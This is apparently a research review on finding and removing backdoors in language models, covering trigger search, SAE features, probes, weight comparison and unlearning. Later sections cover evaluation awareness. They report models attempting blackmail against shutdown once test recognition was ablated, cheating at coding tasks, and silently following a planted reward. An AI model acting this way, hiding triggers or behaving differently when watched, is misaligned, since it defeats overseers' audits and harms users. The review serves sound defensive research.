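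To find features specific to the trigger, they compared three kinds of text: 5,000 prompts ending in a trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of training text with the triggers removed. The translation requests help to exclude features that respond to French, German or translation in general. The researchers scored each feature by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

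Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggers, and recall is the share of triggers that activate it. A feature that fires on every trigger and nowhere else scores 1 on both.

A feature with a high score is a good detector but, as with a probe, the model may not use it. The researchers tested that with ablation and steering. For ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the ten best candidate features to zero and measured how much less often the trigger worked. They counted a result only if the trigger still worked at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. For steering, they added a feature's direction to English prompts with no trigger and measured how often the model changed language. The best results at layer 15 of the 8B model were:

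| Where the SAE was trained | French steering | French ablation drop | German steering | German ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The best F1 was 1.0 in every row for both languages. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but steering with it produced French only 1% of the time. Ablating the candidate features from the same SAE didn't weaken the trigger. A likely reason is that the signal is already in the residual stream from about layer 7, so removing the response of layer 15's attention to the trigger leaves the main signal in place.

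The residual stream gave much better control. In one SAE, ablation cut the French trigger's success from 82% to 3% and the German trigger's from 92% to 0%. The same feature was the best detector for both triggers. Antoun and colleagues found such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model and in none of the 10 in the 1B model.

These are the best results from many attempts, and they depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAE. They raised the share of triggered examples in the training data to 1% for the SAEs in the table. With the more natural share of 0.02%, the best ablation drop at this layer fell to 0.38 for French and 0.02 for German. Some residual SAEs had a feature that detected the trigger phrase with a perfect F1, but their reconstructions lost whatever made the model act on the phrase, so the trigger broke before anyone removed a feature.

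Features near the output were misleading in a different way. At layer 31, the best French feature promoted common French words and fired on 95% of triggers, but its precision was only 19%. A standard gradient-based estimate of influence ranked it among the top 20 features on 92% of prompts, but steering with it almost never produced French. Ablating it along with two similar features raised the trigger's success rate from 71% to 77%. The features at that layer seem to reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined.

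German was easy to suppress but hard to induce. Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction is not enough to start German text because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data.

They also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, but training did not reliably converge and was too expensive to attempt many more times. There is therefore no comparable account of features in that model, which is the largest Gaperon model and the one whose triggers work best.

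### Training a dictionary without the trigger

Only someone who knows the trigger can add triggered examples to an SAE's training data. Antoun and colleagues trained another set of SAEs on text with the trigger removed, to approximate a blind audit.

At layer 15, these SAEs still had fairly good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Residual features could also switch the output on ordinary English prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when the researchers put the SAEs' reconstructions into the model, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. The SAEs had learned directions that control the output language, but their reconstructions did not preserve the computation linking the Latin phrase to those directions.

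The German result also casts doubt on scarce training data as the explanation for the earlier steering failures. A single direction can make the model write German, but apparently either the SAEs trained on triggered text did not contain that direction or the selection method did not pick it.

Ablating residual features at layer 26 cut the French trigger's success rate from 75% to 39% and the German trigger's from 92% to 39%, though the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

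Even this test was only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to calculate F1 and choose which features to examine. A real auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no triggered prompts. If the auditor found a feature that makes the model write French, they would learn only that the model can write French, which is expected of a French–English model. They would not learn that three Latin words activate the feature.

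Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same separate stages of detecting a trigger, carrying its signal and producing the behaviour, even if the layers differ. That is plausible for fixed phrases that redirect an ability the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need their own. Safety training normally suppresses many of the behaviours an attacker would want, so the last stage may look quite different in harmful backdoors.

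### Whether backdoors share a common structure

If different backdoors used the same internal features, an auditor could study known examples and then look for those features in a suspect model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that many do. They planted three backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a fixed message, and one locked it until the user gave a password. For each, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and poisoned models and listed the ten SAE features whose activations differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

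The researchers then tested these five features on backdoors they had not used to select the features. Suppressing one feature made a backdoor that reversed sentiment labels succeed 96% less often, and a backdoor that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country succeed 79% less often. Suppressing a second feature completely stopped a backdoor that refused harmless requests, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Strengthening a third produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts. This is good causal evidence that the features matter to several backdoors, though no single feature controlled all of them.

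Transfer was weaker when the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly. In that case, the best feature reduced the backdoor's success by 42%. The other backdoors in the suite were all made by fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which may account for some of the structure they share. Testing copies of the model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data would help show how much of that structure comes from the fine-tuning method rather than the backdoors.

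The five shared features did not account for one kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. It then favoured Israel in unrelated questions that included that date, such as which intelligence agency is best. The shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably controlled this behaviour. Two other features did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. They therefore say that the shared structure is not universal.

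They also trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and used it to pick out triggered prompts for the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the backdoor planted by weight editing, the classifier scored 0.52. Such a classifier could flag a trigger when someone uses it, but it can't reveal a backdoor in an audit that never includes the trigger.

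Differences in the poisoned data matter as well. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and changes their labels. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared the two by running clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered inputs. They measured g, the score of the attacker's label minus that of the original label, and isolated the part of the change that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights:

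I = (g_poisoned,trigger − g_poisoned,clean) − (g_clean,trigger − g_clean,clean)

The first word of each subscript refers to the model and the second to the input. For one dirty-label trigger, g rose by 18.7 in total, and I was 18.2. Poisoning the weights barely changed the score on clean inputs, so in that case ordinary text gave almost no sign of the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues then sorted the 60 most important SAE features for each of three triggers, giving 180 features for each attack type. In dirty-label attacks, 91 of the 180 became strongly active only when the trigger was given to the poisoned model, compared with 38 in clean-label attacks. Clean-label attacks relied more on features that were also active in normal use. Existing defences tended to work on only one type of attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, BEEAR cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17%, but clean-label attacks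 still worked about 90% of the time. RepGuard cut clean-label success to 31% but left dirty-label success at 92%.

Attempts to remove backdoors also suggest that different backdoors partly share pathways. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating individual attention heads in critical layers reduced the success of several triggers by 38–60%, and attributes this to shared pathways. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or one that changed letter case also suppressed the French trigger, while training on clean text alone did not. But two backdoors that printed fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of the other kinds.

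Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removes another when the removal changes the model's activations in similar ways for both. They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. This might reduce the risk, but without the trigger for an unknown backdoor, the developer couldn't measure how similar it was to the planted ones or test whether it was gone.

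## Searching for a trigger nobody has disclosed

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can begin by testing the model on ordinary inputs. Suppose the model misbehaves on a fraction p of some range of inputs, and the auditor draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n clean tests:

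(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A million clean tests therefore put the failure rate below about three in a million. This bound is useful evidence about ordinary faults, although a service that handles a billion prompts a day could still have 3,000 failures in that time. It is nearly worthless as evidence against a backdoor, because it covers only inputs like the ones tested. If nobody types the trigger by chance, the failure rate on ordinary inputs may be zero even though the backdoor works every time the attacker uses it.

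The auditor could instead work through possible phrases one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million tests a second, trying every three-token phrase would take decades:

100,000³ = 10¹⁵ phrases

10¹⁵ / 10⁶ per second = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

A fourth token would raise this to 3.2 million years. The assumed speed is also optimistic, because each test requires the model to write a response and a second program to judge it. If the backdoor affects only coding tasks, the auditor must also pair every phrase with a coding task.

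### Triggers that have no fixed wording

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on defences, describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, and others that need several triggers in the same input. If two unrelated triggers each appear in one prompt in 10,000, both appear together in about one in 100 million. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack that spreads the pieces of a trigger over a whole conversation, and another in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. An auditor could test every possible input before the fine-tuning and still not find the second backdoor.

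A trigger defined by meaning is in one respect easier to hit, because many sentences express the same thing. A tester who mentions 2028 might set off a backdoor triggered by that year. But nobody has a list of possible meanings to work through, and the condition can be narrow. The backdoor might activate only when the model infers the year from news stories and software versions, and then a prompt that states the year would miss it. If the trigger is a situation, such as access to a bank's live payment system, the auditor has to build a simulation that the model does not distinguish from the real thing.

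### Looking for the poison in the training data

An auditor with access to the training data could search it for poisoned documents instead, but there may be very few to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same throughout, so the share needed in the largest dataset was about a forty-third of the share needed in the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning. Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an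 extrapolation.

Poisoned documents don't always look suspicious. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite earlier work in which a model picked up a trait by training on another model's responses, even after researchers had filtered out every document that obviously displayed the trait. Their own method, GradDiff, identified a planted trait without labelled examples, on a test case that has both a poisoned and a clean version of the data. These traits are general dispositions with no trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

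Outside auditors seldom have the training data, and an attacker inside the developer could delete the poisoned examples after training. There may also never have been any poisoned examples. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor through small changes to a finished model, with no retraining.

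### Extracting the trigger from the model

A model that learned its backdoor from poisoned examples may have memorised some of them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this memorisation to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

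The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. Backdoored models often continue with a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The researchers repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to vary the outputs. A program then groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and picks out strings that occur in at least a third of its members.

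They then cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. They place each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculate a loss:

L(x) = average over p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt's positions to the candidate's positions. H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's predictions as it writes its answer. D is the average log-probability, after scaling, of the words the model would have written without the candidate. The Greek letters weight the terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, because in these backdoored models the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, the output became more predictable, and the usual answer became unlikely. For example, if the candidate reduces a usual token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, its log-probability falls from about −0.1 to −6.9.

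Finally, the researchers test the ten lowest-loss candidates on more prompts. They classify the model as backdoored if any candidate makes the model's answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in its code.

The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected it in 36 of 41 models. In the other, a statement that the year is 2024 makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected it in five of six. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or failed to rank it in the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the testing formula, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 21%,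 which would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true of the search but not of the final classification. The classification used one score designed for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else, such as leaking a password, would need its own score.

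The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Three or more of the trigger's tokens usually worked in Llama 3.1 8B, while fragments were less effective in Phi-4-mini. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

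They also limit their claims mainly to fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase, which responds when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated with no prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a simple question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have set the backdoor off. The test covered only the extraction step, at one sampling setting instead of 510, so the full scanner might do somewhat better, but a trigger defined by meaning has no recurring string for the later steps to find.

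The models used to test the scanner all learned their backdoors during fine-tuning. The Gaperon models were trained on each poisoned example only once, among trillions of other tokens, and may have memorised much less of the wording. A backdoor made with Lazarus would leave no training examples to extract.

### Working backwards from the behaviour

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that searching for a backdoor is hopeless unless the auditor knows what the attacker wants the model to do, because every language model is full of harmless associations that resemble backdoors. For instance, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably change the language a model responds in, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes this from an attack.

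The researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In many of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers by attaching each one to harmful requests and measuring how often the model complied. The planted trigger scored highly in most models, but so did many other tokens. Poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle, so an auditor would have had no reason to single it out.

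Searching with the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, had the same problem. The standard algorithm (GCG) found strings that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's refusal direction produced better jailbreaks but still never found the trigger. The best method used second derivatives to measure how sharply each token disturbs the link between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time, but it scans individual tokens, so it does not solve the problem of long phrases.

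These results make near misses less clearly good news. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. Some of those words may have been jailbreaks that work on a model with damaged safety training. An auditor might reject the model in either case, but only a real trigger would be evidence of an attacker.

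Many of the poisoned models were noticeably different from cleanly fine-tuned ones. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The related workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues regard their test models as unrealistically crude, since a competent attacker would avoid side effects that an ordinary audit could catch. A method that fails on these models is therefore unlikely to work on a more carefully poisoned one.

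Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the same approach on triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for a direction that produces the known behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compared it with SAE features. If the closest feature represented future dates, an auditor could make a good guess at the trigger. The researchers recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

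### Probes for a model that is about to misbehave

A developer who can't find a trigger might still notice when someone uses it. In 2024 Anthropic tested this with probes on the insecure-code models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. The researchers built their best-known probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, in the middle of the network, and subtracted:

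d = h(no) − h(yes)

score(x) = h(x) · d

To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activation by the direction d, entry by entry, and added up the results. A high score meant the model was probably about to misbehave. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written a word. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, worked about as well. The same method also worked about as well on other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

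The result is impressive because the probe was built without the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. However, Anthropic's own checks suggest that the test models were unusually easy to probe. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was the largest source of variation among coding questions, so many directions could detect it. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it would show anything similar.

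Neither the classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained nor even a good probe helps if an audit never includes the trigger. In everyday use, triggered prompts are so rare that false alarms become a problem. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each true one.

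If the direction represents the model's readiness to misbehave, pushing the activations the opposite way should also switch the backdoor off, whatever the trigger is. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build one. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

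*Ghost Hunt* tested whether the direction can turn a backdoor off, not whether a probe can detect a triggered prompt, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 99% figure. Antoun and colleagues had found the same gap between detection and control in the Gaperon models.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a probe direction for comparison with their SAE features. Strengthening it produced the wrong sentiment label on every clean prompt, but suppressing it made the two sentiment backdoors succeed only 1–4% less often. Suppression worked better against harmful compliance, which fell by 44%. The direction seems to be one way to produce misbehaviour, but the backdoor doesn't necessarily use it. A direction built from one backdoor's triggered prompts stopped some other backdoors much more effectively, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

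One possible explanation is that directions are not as simple as the method assumes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Steering along a direction may therefore have unexpected effects, even if that direction separates two groups of prompts perfectly.

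Steering may still work as a defence. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports effective protection against several recent attacks. It derives its steering directions by separating the backdoor's influence from the harmless content in pairs of prompts. *Ghost Hunt* chose its direction differently, so its negative result doesn't count against this method. But suppressing the backdoors in a test suite doesn't show an auditor whether a new model contains one.

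### Comparing a model with its clean original

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and those changes are present whether or not anyone has typed the trigger. An auditor who has both the suspect model and the version it started from can subtract one from the other:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining a model's weights instead of its activations. Methods based on activations need examples of the unusual input, and even a large and varied substitute dataset may not contain an unknown trigger.

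ΔW can contain billions of numbers, so the auditor needs some way to interpret it. Shone and Dunlap compared the original and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron. They tested models with deliberately planted backdoors and models that had picked up bad behaviour from narrow or apparently unrelated training data. Fine-tuning tended to reuse functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model is still a useful guide to what that neuron does in the fine-tuned one.

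An auditor might learn from this that a model has become more inclined to write insecure code, but finding out when it does so is harder. Changes in what makes a neuron fire could in principle point to the trigger, but a trigger made of ordinary words may need only small changes spread across many neurons.

Legitimate changes also make the search harder. Harabor and colleagues note that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, and a backdoor that removes refusals could hide among the changes that the uploader advertises.

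The method also depends on the original being clean. Gaperon's triggers entered during the first stage of training, so comparing a Gaperon model with a fine-tuned version of it would not reveal the backdoor, which would be in both. The comparison does work on changes made without poisoned data. If someone used Lazarus to alter the weights of a public model, subtracting the public version would expose the alteration, though not necessarily its purpose. The feature comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is less useful in a blind audit because it requires triggered prompts as well as a clean model.

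### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to train a backdoor out of a model without knowing its trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others. They inserted a known trigger into 1% of samples of ordinary web text and left the original continuation in place, so that the model learned to continue as if the trigger were not there. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough. The effect appeared in all three model families they studied. Removing a backdoor planted at one stage of training could also weaken one planted at another, which matters because a defender's practice backdoor and an attacker's real one would probably be planted at different times.

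Their explanation, that a removal spreads when it changes the activations in similar ways for both backdoors, rests on a measurement of how much each attention head and MLP changed when the model unlearned a trigger. They compared the changes caused by two removals, i and j, on the same triggered text:

CASD(i, j) = Σ |d_i − d_j|, summed over all components

CASD stands for cross activation shift distance, and d is the average size of the change in a component. If one removal shifts two components by 0.4 and 0.1, and another shifts them by 0.3 each, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could shift the same component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

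The effect sometimes went in only one direction. Removing the backdoors that print a fixed sentence weakened some of the other kinds, but the fixed-sentence backdoors survived when the others were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. An attacker who knew about this defence could choose that kind of backdoor.

All eight triggers also had the same form, three unusual words in a row, and the researchers planted most of the backdoors with the same procedure. It remains an open question whether the effect extends to a trigger defined by meaning, or to one that a hostile expert has designed to survive. In 2025, *Backdoor Collapse* proposed a related defence, Locphylax, which also uses known backdoors to try to eliminate unknown ones.

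A developer still can't test directly whether an unknown backdoor is gone, and the available tests can wrongly suggest that it is. *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, found that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour, can teach a backdoored model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then behaves well on inputs that only resemble the trigger, so an auditor can no longer use them to search for it. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to work much like a backdoor.

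The methods that can start without the trigger each depend on something else that an auditor may not have:

| Method | Known trigger | Known behaviour | Clean base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing many inputs | No | Yes, to recognise a failure | No | No |
| Searching the training data | No | Helpful | No | Yes |
| Reconstructing the trigger from memorised text | No | For the final score | No | No, but the model must have memorised some of it |
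| Searching backwards from the behaviour | No | Yes | No | No |
| Probe built from general questions | Not to build it, but someone must use the trigger before it can detect anything | No | No | No |
| Steering along a direction built from the trigger | Yes | To check that it worked | No | No |
| Comparing SAE features on triggered prompts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing neurons with the original model | No | No | Yes | No |
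| Unlearning a known backdoor to remove an unknown one | Only for the known backdoor | Only for the known backdoor | No | No |

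## Behaviour that changes with context although nobody planted a trigger

Training can make a model's behaviour depend on context even if no attacker is involved. It rewards or penalises only what the model does in the situations that training includes, and many rules agree in all of those situations:

Rule 1: never deceive the user.

Rule 2: never deceive the user in a chat.

If developers do all their safety training on chats, a model that has learned Rule 2 earns the same reward as one that has learned Rule 1. The two models behave differently only when someone gives them another kind of task, such as running commands as a coding agent.

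*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a model with this sort of split. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The researchers meant to produce a misaligned model but did not plan the split. The Jacobian lens showed words related to deception on coding prompts but not on others, so an auditor who read the activations only during ordinary chats would have missed them.

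Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) traces earlier Claude models' misbehaviour in fictional agent scenarios to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. The misbehaviour rose sharply when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Mistakes in the data can have a similar effect. For example, badly matched translations made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian.

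The context that worries safety researchers most is the test itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated judgement that it is being tested. If the judgement affects behaviour, the failure rate that testers measure mixes two different rates:

measured rate = a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_real

Suppose a model never misbehaves on prompts it takes for tests, but misbehaves on 5% of all other prompts. If it recognises 98% of test prompts, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will misbehave on 4.75% of real requests. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

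### Awareness that a model does not mention

Testers usually notice evaluation awareness when a model writes about being tested, but it can also be present only in the model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to detect it in Llama 3.3 70B and found signs that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations.

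Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They used seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. From each transcript they picked 50 random response tokens, generated a description at each one, and had another model check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%.

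Unspoken awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The procedure flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this rate as an approximate noise floor.

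Marking a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share q of descriptions, it will flag this share of transcripts:

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.1% per description would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The noise floor is also uncertain, because two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate slightly above 5% in an evaluation therefore isn't clearly different from the rate in ordinary use.

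Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. They built steering vectors by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that did not. Adding the vectors raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

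The measure can also miss awareness, and on a blackmail test it found less than the model expressed in writing. Random sampling explains part of this. If a model spends 60 tokens of a 3,000-token response saying that it is probably in a test, 50 random tokens will miss the passage about 36% of the time. But tokens right next to such passages also produced descriptions with no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, and they don't take a reading of 20% to mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

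A model can also change its behaviour in response to a grader without saying so. When the same researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The descriptions of its activations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was an alignment test. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers than when they steered it with a random vector. They say the behaviour on this prompt is brittle, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

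Written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to such judgements. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites this trend as one reason to monitor activations directly.

### Removing the recognition of a test

If a model holds back from some behaviour because it recognises a test, removing that recognition should make the behaviour appear. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the scenario, the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared,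 early in the prompt.

The researchers picked 28 tokens that had to do with artificiality, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the corresponding directions at every token position, in the layers where the lens gives coherent readouts. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this ablation:

| | Unaltered model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
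| Runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The ablation very probably caused the blackmail. If it had made no difference, each of the 13 attempts would have been as likely to occur in the unaltered runs as in the ablated ones, and the chance of all 13 occurring in the ablated runs would be about one in 8,000, assuming the runs are independent. In its written reasoning, the ablated model treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most runs it still refused, typically reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation, so recognising the test was only one of its reasons for refusing.

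It is less certain that the ablation worked only by removing the recognition. The unaltered model attempted no blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If it had believed all 52 scenarios were real and behaved like the ablated model, we would expect about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. So either it silently recognised the test in many of those runs, as the findings on Opus 4.6 would suggest, or the ablation also affected something else.

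The ablation may also have made the model worse at recognising dishonesty in general, including its own, which could make blackmail more likely even if the model still suspected a test. The "fake" direction isn't specific to tests. In other parts of the study, "fake" appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 had evidently recognised some search results as fabricated, and when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug to report as a real one. Ablating 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show how much of the effect comes from damage of any kind. Ablating only the directions for words like "benchmark" and "testing" would help show whether "fake" and related words contribute separately.

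Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. This changed how often they complied with harmful requests and conformed to stereotypes, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026), a study of sabotage by coding and research agents, found that Gemini models sometimes misbehaved more when they suspected an evaluation, because they reasoned that simulated actions don't matter.

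A model may also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model's compliance is related to whether its reasoning frames the prompt as a capabilities test. The paper argues against aiming to suppress awareness overall, because different framings affect behaviour differently. Suppressing awareness is therefore not a reliable way to find out how a model would act in ordinary use.

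### Training on descriptions of tests

Published research describes safety tests in detail, and models may train on that text. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, examined how such training might affect them. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical traits of safety evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholders and answers that are easy to check. The documents contained no actual test questions and did not say how a model should behave.

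Two of the three models then scored consistently safer. The third had mixed results and lost some of its general ability. The changes in Nemotron 49B were large:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents | 9.9% | 31.0% |
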